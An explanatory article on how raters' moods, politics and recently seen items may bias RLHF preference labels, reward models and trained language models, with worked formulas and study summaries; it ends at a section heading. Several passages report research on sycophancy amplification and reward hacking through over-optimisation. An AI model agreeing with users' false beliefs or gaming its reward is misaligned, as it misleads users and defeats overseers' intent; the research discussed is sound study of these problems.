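# How raters' moods and politics affect preference data and reward models

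## How do people's judgements become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. A person compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions to adjust the language model. The method suits qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tact or helpfulness, because people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

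The people who make these choices are called raters. If their politics or moods affect their choices, a model that predicts those choices well may pick up the effects too. The evidence is more direct for politics than for mood. Researchers have measured political differences between raters and have trained models that reproduce them. On mood and stress, there are studies of related labelling tasks and a good deal of general psychology, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.

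### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. The comparisons come after this fine-tuning.

Suppose a user writes that a landlord refuses to return a deposit, and asks what to do. The model produces two responses. Response A opens with a sentence of sympathy and then lists some steps to take. Response B lists the same steps with no preamble. A rater reads both and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early RLHF work, with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, explains that developers usually discard the grades and train only on which response won, a record called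 the preference label. The label is the same whether the rater could barely choose or felt strongly. It also shows only that one response beat the other, and both may have been poor.

When several raters judge the same pair, the developer has to merge their answers, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this merging as a separate step in the pipeline, and it matters a good deal when raters disagree for political reasons.

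The labels then go into a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model currently scores the sympathetic response (A) at 1.2 and the plain one (B) at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 in 100 raters would choose A. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. If a rater chooses A, training widens the gap a little. If a rater chooses B, training narrows it by more than twice as much, because the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.31. Over many labels, these changes balance out when the predicted share equals the observed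 share. If 69 in 100 raters prefer A, the gap settles at ln(69/31), which is about 0.8.

In practice, hardly any pair gets a hundred votes, so the reward model has to generalise across pairs. If responses that open sympathetically win more often than they lose over thousands of unrelated comparisons, the reward model will come to score sympathetic openings higher, even in conversations no rater saw.

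A reward model also compresses many influences into a single number per response. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the labelling interface. He adds that preferences drift during and after labelling and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a circle, so the reward model fits the nearest consistent ranking.

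In the last step, the developer trains the language model. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a penalty is subtracted from each score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The penalty, called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of its starting point, which keeps the model from drifting towards strange text that the reward model overrates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the language model, scoring each response by how much more probable it has become since training began.

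DPO therefore offers no protection against skewed labels, and it removes one of the places where someone could have looked for the skew. Developers also usually run either method more than once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers update the preference data and the reward models.

### Who the raters are, and what anyone knows about them

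According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, mostly through specialist vendors. His example of a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions, the labels arrive in weekly batches, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. Because one workforce does the labelling within a few weeks, an election campaign or a bad month at the vendor could affect a large part of a dataset.

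In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical report from July 2026, Anthropic describes hiring crowd workers through online platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, under contracts that set wellness standards. Safety evaluation and adversarial testing can involve unpleasant material. If the same workers also do preference selection, they may compare ordinary responses, such as two polite emails, right after seeing that material.

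Users of chatbots also supply judgements. Some chatbots sometimes show two responses side by side and ask which is better, and many put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Depending on the product, the company may train on these clicks or only use them to compare its models. Anthropic's public notice on model training lists conversations that users submit as feedback among the company's sources of training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records both human annotation and the company's own products as sources. Users don't get the instructions that paid raters get, and they often judge answers to questions they care about, so mood and politics may affect their judgements more.

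Preference data reveal very little about the raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found that an outside analyst of an RLHF dataset can typically see the prompt, the responses and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. Such datasets usually omit what the rater had read beforehand, hours on task, breaks, workload and any direct measure of how the rater felt. They also don't show how the rater votes. Timestamps are still useful because they let an analyst ask whether labels from late in a shift differ from early ones.

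### Traits, states and two kinds of error

Party, age and values are rater traits, which last and differ between people. Mood, stress and fatigue are rater states, which can change within one person in an afternoon. Researchers look for a trait's effect by comparing people, but to find a state's effect they need to study the same people under different conditions or assign people to conditions at random. Otherwise, a difference between tired and rested raters might only reflect who takes the late shift.

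The standard method assumes that the labels reflect one stable probability that A beats B, and that disagreement is noise around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk relax this by letting the score also depend on the rater's state, r(x, y | s) for prompt x, response y and state s. The reward model is not given s, so it fits the average over the states the raters happened to be in.

The kind of error determines whether that average is misleading. In the landlord example, with invented figures, if one click in ten lands on the wrong button regardless of what the responses contain, the share choosing A drops from 69 to about 65 in 100, and the score gap shrinks from 0.80 to about 0.63. This random error weakens the measured preference without reversing it, so with enough labels A still comes out ahead.

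Suppose instead that every click is deliberate, but tired raters like sympathy more and choose A 85 times in 100. If half of all labels come from tired raters, the overall share choosing A rises to 77 in 100 and the gap to about 1.21. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same mix of raters would only make the estimate of 77 more precise. A consistent shift like this is rater state bias when it comes from the raters' condition and not from the responses, and part of it can survive averaging and pass into the trained model.

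Differences that come from traits are harder to call errors. Coyne distinguishes several jobs that a rater might be doing. Raters may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, where a liberal and a conservative ought to give the same answer. They may be supplying evidence, either about a plain fact or about what a community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority of their own over the system's behaviour, as representatives of the public, in which case political disagreement is part of what the developer set out to collect. It is hard to see why a rater's headache should influence the result in any of these jobs. The closest exception is probably a distressed user who rates an answer meant for distressed people, because the user's state is part of what makes the judgement informative.

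### How much of the signal is still human in 2026

Training now depends less on people's judgements than the pipeline above suggests. For many tasks, a program can supply the reward by checking whether the answer to a maths problem matches or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever possible because they cost almost nothing, return the same score every time, and have fewer exploitable flaws than a learned reward model. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric as a set of explicit criteria for quality, each assessed by a language model, with the results combined into a single reward.

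Some published recipes use RLHF in only part of training, or not at all. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a large open model from the chip company NVIDIA. Its developers first ran one broad reinforcement-learning stage with checkable rewards, covering software engineering, search, maths and many other areas. They then trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models and distilled their abilities into the final model. RLHF was the central method for the chat teacher. It was also one of the methods used for a teacher of instruction following and factuality, where it helped to preserve helpfulness and general response quality. Lightning, a smaller sibling, went through only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards after pretraining, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

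*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models, which output only a score, on tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the flagship language model itself judges responses using rubrics, and the developers say that this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

Human preferences can still matter when they supply only a small share of the training signal. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice of using checkable rewards for tasks with definite outcomes and RLHF for more subjective ones. Its own method ranks responses by correctness first and uses a preference-based score only to order those that are equally correct. Tone, tact and the handling of contested questions are among the subjective matters, where a rater's mood or politics could most easily affect the labels. Using fewer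 human labels for maths and coding therefore does little to reduce that risk.

AI judges often depend on human raters too, because developers train them on human labels. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before it gives its scores. Its training data combined HelpSteer3, a public set of human preference labels, with a selection of votes by visitors to the model-comparison site Arena and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data for a different model, so any leanings in those raters' labels have now gone into training more than one system. Many teams, Lambert notes, collect no labels and rely on AI feedback or on a reward model built by someone else. This makes the original raters even harder to trace.

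Companies still buy human comparisons to test their models. Arena sells this service, and Lambert puts its annualized revenue at about $100 million within about eight months of the launch. But there is no public figure for how much human preference data goes into training the leading models, and Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest ones unknown. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

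## When does a shift in raters' judgement survive averaging?

More labels average out random errors but not a consistent shift, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for the size of what remains. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater in an ordinary state prefers response A. Suppose that a fraction f of the labels come from raters in some altered state, such as stress, and that this state raises their probability of choosing A by d. The overall share of labels favouring A is then

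p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + d) = p₀ + f × d

The size of the shift does not depend on the number of labels. If a fifth of the labels come from affected raters (f = 0.2), and those raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose A (d = 0.15), an even split becomes 53% for A. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 1.6 percentage points, so a developer might attribute the 3-point shift to chance. With 100,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.16 points, and the developer would be very confident in a figure that is 3 points off.

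If as many affected raters lean away from A as towards it, and by the same amount, d averages to zero and their moods only add ordinary noise. The shift can also differ between prompts, and should be near zero where the rater's state is irrelevant to the judgement. Nobody has measured f or d for preference labels, so 0.2 and 0.15 are only illustrations.

The same problem appears in older work on labelling. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out that algorithms for deciding which labels to buy next typically assume random noise, which leaves out any bias the annotators share.

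### What correlation between raters changes

Raters who work for the same vendor, under the same instructions and on the same schedule, may also make similar errors. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is zero when members of a group are no more alike than strangers and one when they are identical. For groups of n raters who each give one label, the survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect is

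D = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

The number of raters divided by D is the number of independent raters who would give the same precision. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, which makes D 20.9, so the raters count as about 48. With a correlation of 0.2, they count as about 25. Hiring more people into the same groups barely helps, because the effective size of one group cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives this limit for repeated ratings by a language model. At a correlation of 0.1 the limit is ten per group, so five groups of any size count as fewer than 50 raters.

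The shift f × d stays at 3 points, but the standard error grows from 1.6 points to about 7, so an analyst who allowed for the correlation could easily miss the shift.

Bias and correlation are harder to separate in practice than in the formulas. If bad months at a vendor push labels towards A about as often as away from it, the effect averages out over many datasets. But a developer who bought only one of them would still train on whatever lean it had.

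No one has measured ρ among the people who label preference data, but there are measurements for language models acting as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judged 1,133 pairs of responses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges even when they all agreed. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three sets of language questions that many people had already answered, and compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the people's. The whole panel matched the human spread about as closely as two to four randomly drawn human answers would. On the set where the panel did worst, it was equivalent to 2.3 human answers, and adding any number of similar models was projected to raise that only to 2.4. Human raters may well be less alike than language models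 trained on much the same text, so these figures can't replace a measurement of ρ among human raters.

### From three percentage points to a trained model

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, when the share preferring A moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the fitted difference in reward moves by

Δr = ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.12

Reinforcement learning then acts on that difference. If training reached its optimum, the probability of each response would be proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Adding Δr to the reward difference therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(Δr/λ). This factor is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1 and about 11 with a weaker penalty of 0.05.

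To see what those factors mean, suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and raters in an ordinary state have no preference between them. If the labels lean 3 points toward A, then out of every 100 times that the trained model writes one of the two, it would write A about 77 times under the stronger penalty and 92 times under the weaker one, a lean of 27 or 42 points.

This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the pair exactly and that the language model reaches the optimum. In practice, a reward model has to fit many pairs at once and misses most of them slightly, and training stops short of the optimum. The penalty strengths are illustrative and are meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores.

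The exponential also magnifies preferences unrelated to raters' moods. In the landlord example, a penalty of 0.1 would turn the score gap of 0.8 into odds of about 3,000 to 1, and multiplying or dividing those odds by 3.3 would hardly change what the model writes. The bias can therefore change the model's output most where raters would otherwise be nearly tied, as they might be over how much sympathy to offer before the advice.

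Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, formally analyse the same mechanism for a different bias, models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that optimisation makes agreement more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/λ) than its other responses. When optimisation is light, comparing average rewards is enough. The change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never agrees, because optimisation then has little variation to act on.

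They then trace the reward gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create it. The gap depends on the average log-odds that agreement wins these comparisons, not on how many it wins. If raters mildly favoured agreement in most pairs but rejected it almost unanimously in a few, the reward could still be lower for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They also had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and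 less common on the others. The experiment supports the amplification step but doesn't show what tilted the rewards. The theory also assumes unlimited data and an ideal optimum.

### Which moods cancel in a comparison

Some moods never shift a comparison, because a comparison depends only on the difference between two impressions. The psychologist Louis Thurstone considered this in the 1920s. He expected a judge in a "generous" mood to think better of both objects in a pair, and a judge in a "mean" mood to think worse of both. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains the reasoning for examiners who compare students' scripts. If S(A) and S(B) are the positions of two scripts on a scale of quality, and F is the judge's severity, then the judge's impressions, leaving out random error, are S(A) − F and S(B) − F. The difference between them is S(A) − S(B), which doesn't depend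 on F.

On a rating scale, F remains in the score. A rater might give response A five out of seven on a bad day and response B six on a good day, yet prefer A when comparing the two side by side.

A rater's state can also change what the rater values. To allow for this, write the score of response y in state s as

r(y | s) = q(y) + m(s) + w(s) × g(y)

where q is the part of the judgement that does not depend on state, m is the general lift or drop that a mood gives to everything, g is how warm the response is, and w is the weight the rater gives to warmth. The difference between two responses is

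r(A | s) − r(B | s) = q(A) − q(B) + w(s) × (g(A) − g(B))

The general mood m cancels, but the weight w remains unless the responses are equally warm. In the landlord example, both responses list the same steps, so q is the same for each. If warmth is 1 for the sympathetic response and 0 for the plain one, the gap of 0.8 is the weight that ordinary raters give to sympathy. The tired raters chose the sympathetic response 85 times in 100, which implies a weight of about 1.73. If both responses had opened with equal sympathy, tired and rested raters would have chosen between them at the same rates.

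Bramley describes the same limit on the method. Judges may differ in severity, but they must share one idea of what makes a script better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strained raters give more weight to immediate emotional validation. That would be a change in w, so it would not cancel.

Even where raters' states do not cancel out, the fitted scores might still rank responses by how good raters find them on average. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the day of the week. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one drawn at random. That ranking matches the one by average value if the hidden context adds independent noise, with the same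 well-behaved distribution, to every response. A mood that favours warmth breaks this condition because it raises the value of all the warm responses together.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, but a minority need the information badly. Comparisons record only which option each student prefers, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave the grants out. Averaging numerical ratings of usefulness would have reflected how much the minority cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Comparisons remove the effect of a rater's general mood, but they also lose information about how strongly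 the rater feels.

Direct comparisons may also exaggerate small differences. For *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses and rewrote the one a language-model judge had rejected to make it more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when comparing the two directly, but in only about 9% when scoring each separately. In another test, with responses designed to be equally good, the judges gave most pairs identical scores but rarely called a tie in a direct comparison. The judges were all language models, but if people behave similarly, a mood that makes warmth more attractive would affect comparisons more than ratings, even though comparisons are better at removing the effect of a generally bad mood.

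### Why held-out accuracy misses a shared bias

Developers usually check a reward model on labelled pairs held out from training, counting how often the model gives the higher score to the response the rater preferred. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, this check cannot reveal a bias present in both the training labels and the held-out labels.

Testing on held-out labels can even favour the biased model if the same shift affected those labels. Suppose that 48% of raters in an ordinary state prefer sympathetic openings to plain ones, and that a shift of 3 percentage points raises this to 51% in both the training and the test labels. A reward model that learned the shift would rank the sympathetic response first and match 51% of the test labels, while one that kept the original ranking would match 49%. With test labels from unaffected raters, the biased model would score 48% and the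 other 52%.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated a related problem, in which the same people supply a model's training data and then evaluate it. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the staff of two labelling companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same smaller model on each set. Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time. The result shows how much a score can depend on who evaluates the model, although the training data were written answers rather than preference labels and no people took part.

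New judgements from other people can reveal biases that the held-out labels miss. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and language-model judges with human majorities on features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and in more than half of those about jargon and vagueness. But new raters help only if they were not affected by whatever shifted the original raters' judgement. A second team at the same vendor in the same month might have the same bias.

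Held-out accuracy has another weakness, which would remain even if the labels were perfect. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses that the language model is currently writing, and these may differ a lot from those in the test set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark can be misleading for this reason.

### Optimising an imperfect reward

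Any error in the reward scores matters more the further training pushes a language model towards high scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small invented example in which a model has three possible responses. It writes two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The third is the least acceptable, but it gets the highest score because the reward overrates a superficial feature it has. The reward looks sensible on the model's usual responses because it ranks the two common ones correctly, but strong optimisation still moves probability to the rare bad one.

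Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against those. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds the same pattern in RLHF, in DPO, and when developers pick the highest-scoring of several responses.

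Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Gains from extra data therefore come very slowly, and a developer with few comparisons should keep the model close to its starting point. They tested the data part of the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. It still fitted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

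That robustness does not extend to rater state bias. The noise was random and the gold model's score counted as the truth, so the experiments measured how well a reward model recovers its raters' preferences. If a bad month had changed those preferences, the change would have been part of the gold score, and optimising towards it would have looked like success.

The closest evidence from human labels is about response length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that when preference data slightly favours longer responses, RLHF greatly amplifies that preference. It also reports that a language model told to prefer longer responses matched about 57% of the human labels in each of two public collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Some of the preference for length is probably justified, since longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for.

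## Do mood and the items just seen change the labels a person gives?

Mood can change a label only if the same rater might answer the same question differently at another time. Studies of repeated labels show roughly how often people contradict themselves, and so how much mood could matter. These studies can miss an effect of mood, though, because a rater who is miserable both times can give the same answer twice.

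### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgements collected for RLHF do not reflect a settled preference. They searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, while in PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores for single items, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

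The researchers used a small language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair when the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the shifts within raters. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and on 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs, far above the overall 20%, perhaps because a few consistent raters supplied many of the pairs.

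The PluriHarms count is hard to interpret. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful, so some gaps were to be expected. The paper's count of 240 gaps of more than 15 points also conflicts with its own more detailed breakdown, which implies about 370. The three pairs that differed only in wording are more informative: 29% of their paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater scored a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

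PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these, with gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. They had selected the 44 because the scores disagreed, so the figures don't show how often exact repeats disagree. They sorted the cases by what the rater had been judging:

| Researchers' explanation | Cases | Example |
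|---|---|---|
| No real preference to report | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| A misread or confused task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

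This sorting relies on the researchers' reading of each case, since nobody asked the raters what had changed. A bad mood could also lower a rater's score for a friendly greeting from 100 to 10. But a mood that lowered every score equally would not change which response the rater preferred, so some of the inconsistency in PRISM may not appear in preference labels.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract presents the 13-point difference as the effect of this filtering, but it is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

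It is also unclear which raters were more accurate. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

They also tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures predicted raters' inconsistency. These measures explained almost none of it, although small effects remain possible. A developer therefore could not find the inconsistent raters by asking about their politics. Politics could still change which labels people give, since a committed partisan may be very consistent. The inconsistency could come from passing states such as mood, or from chance, but the study didn't measure mood.

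Older work on labelling found similar levels of inconsistency. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to label the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four tasks: spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a word refers to something. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, and they agreed with one another almost as often, 66.7% of the time. The researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and easier items would presumably give higher figures. However, a previous study of hate speech over a similar interval found that raters repeated their own labels 74.5% of the time.

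These figures give a rough limit on what a changing mood could do. Suppose that a rater gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p on each occasion, independently. Two answers then match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For offensive language, the match rate was 74.4%, so p is about 0.85 and a rater departs from their usual answer about 15 times in 100. Moods that change between sessions can explain at most those 15 departures, and inattention and ambiguous wording must explain some of them. This limit is loose because items differ in difficulty, and it doesn't apply to a mood that lasts through both sessions, such as the strain of a bad month.

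Raters also agreed with themselves less as the time between labels grew in two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues describe. One, on matching words between translations, covered intervals of weeks, and the other, on rating scales, covered minutes to days. Memory could explain this as easily as mood, since people asked again soon may recall their first answer. In a collection of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

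### The pull of the item just seen

The items a rater has just seen may affect how they judge the next one. In affective priming, an emotional item pulls the next judgement towards itself, as when a neutral face looks happier after a run of smiling ones. The opposite can also happen. A neutral face may look sadder next to smiling ones, which is a contrast effect, or the rater may feel that a sad face is due after four happy ones, which is the gambler's fallacy. Researchers have found the gambler's fallacy in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

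Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019), in *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, tested which of these tendencies is stronger when crowd workers label faces. They used an image generator to blend photographs of actors into faces ranging from angry or sad to happy, so they knew how positive each face was meant to be. Workers rated the faces on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.

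In the first of three experiments, 49 workers each labelled two sets of 40 faces, one in the same order for everyone and the other in one of five shuffled orders. Workers agreed slightly more when they shared an order, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.250 against 0.219. A second measure of disagreement showed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The second experiment looked at neutral faces in shuffled sequences. For each one, the researchers counted how many positive or negative faces in a row had come just before it, then correlated that count with the rating. In the first ordering they tried, the correlation was 0.194, which is clearly distinguishable from zero but accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. They repeated the analysis for five orderings of each of two image sets:

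| Image set | Significant correlations | Correlations that were not significant |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33, 0.33 and 0.19 | 0.17 and 0.02 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.03, −0.06, −0.18 and −0.19 |

Four of the ten correlations are significant, and all four are positive. Three of the other six are negative, and two of those narrowly miss significance. The results are hard to interpret, partly because the "neutral" faces were not equally neutral. Their average ratings ran from 3.4 to 4.9, so a correlation could appear because a cheerful-looking neutral face happened to follow several smiles. When Shen and colleagues compared ratings of the same face across orderings, they had only 15 to 25 ratings for each and found nothing significant.

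The third experiment was designed to avoid this problem. Some workers saw each neutral face after two, three or four positive faces, and others saw it after the same number of negative faces. Between 50% and 58% of the neutral faces got a higher average rating after positive faces, between 31% and 43% got a lower one, and the rest tied. With only about ten ratings in each condition, no single face showed a significant difference. Some faces were consistently rated more positive after negative faces, as a contrast effect would predict.

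Together, the experiments tend to support priming, but the effect is small and depends on the face and the ordering. The workers also reported their mood before each set, which could have helped separate the effect of mood from that of the previous image, but the paper gives no results for mood.

There is far more data on speech. In *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025) analysed 890,851 labels of English podcast clips and 147,949 of Mandarin ones. Raters had scored each clip from 1 to 7 on three scales: calm to active, negative to positive, and weak to strong. For each label, the researchers looked at the scores the same rater had given in the previous two minutes, then compared the label with the average score other raters gave the clip.

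Raters who had just given only 1s and 2s scored the next clip lower than other raters did, and those who had just given only 6s and 7s scored it higher. For instance, after the sequence 1, 1, 2 on the negative-to-positive scale, the next score averaged about 0.7 points below other raters' scores. After middling scores there was almost no difference. The pattern held in both languages and on all three scales. It also appeared for named emotions. For example, raters who had just labelled several clips "happy" were unusually likely to choose "happy" again.

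These figures probably overstate priming. The researchers classified the preceding clips by the rater's own scores, and some people use the ends of a scale more than others. A rater who gives 6s and 7s to everything would show the same pattern even if no clip affected the rating of the next. Since each rater heard the clips in random order, other people's scores for the preceding clips would be a cleaner measure of what the rater had just heard. Shen and colleagues' finding that a rating tracked the previous rating better than the previous face's intended expression is ambiguous for the same reason.

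For text, the evidence is thinner. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues, in *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP*, had Polish raters score internet comments for 26 qualities on a scale from 0 to 10, with some comments appearing twice. For three of the raters, they measured how negative the preceding texts had been with a weighted sum,

3N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄ + N₅

where N₁ is the negativity score the rater gave the text just before, N₂ the one before that, and so on. The results section reports no clear effect on whether raters changed their scores. The exception was that increases of exactly one point came relatively often after more negative texts. The paper's discussion then treats this as evidence that earlier texts do influence ratings, which is a lot to rest on three people.

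### Does priming reach the trained model?

Martinez-Lucas and colleagues went on to train models to recognise emotion from speech. They estimated how much priming had probably shifted each English clip's average label, then built training sets of equal size from the most and least affected clips. Raters agreed much less about the most affected clips. Their agreement on the calm-to-active scale was 0.31 to 0.35 for those clips and above 0.6 for the least affected ones, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

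The models trained on the affected labels nevertheless did better. On the full range of clips, the model trained on the most affected clips scored 0.654, where 1 means perfect prediction. Models trained on two versions of the least affected set scored 0.615 and 0.602, and one trained on a mix of both kinds scored 0.639. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues had suspected that extreme labels are easier to learn, but their follow-up tests only partly supported this, and they leave the result largely unexplained.

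A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognises emotion better, because the test labels came from the same labelling process. In an earlier experiment, *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) recorded people talking about their lives and asked them how they felt. Some crowd workers then labelled the clips in the order they were spoken, and others labelled them in random order. The labels given in the original order were closer to the speakers' own reports. Yet a model that heard one clip at a time was more accurate at predicting the random-order labels for how positive or negative a clip sounded, with a typical error of 1.13 points, against 1.20 for the original order.

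A rater comparing two replies in the middle of a long chat should take the earlier turns into account, because they help the rater understand the replies. Earlier items are a concern when they are unrelated to the current one, such as when a violent safety case happens to come just before two drafts of a birthday message.

Averaging labels across raters can remove much of that influence if each rater sees the items in a different random order. In the English podcast data, raters heard the clips in different random orders, and the estimated shift for most clips was close to zero. Some raters had just heard something angry and others something cheerful, so priming mostly added noise. If every rater saw the items in the same order, each item would always follow the same one, and averaging would not remove the shared influence. Random order also gives little protection when there are very few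 raters. Shen and colleagues cite two face datasets, of 36,000 and 24,000 images, each labelled by two people.

Nobody seems to have tested whether priming affects preference labels. The rater judges both responses after seeing the same earlier item, so the item's effects on the two judgments would cancel out, as the effects of a general mood would, unless the item changed what the rater wants from a response.

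### Screen design as a comparison

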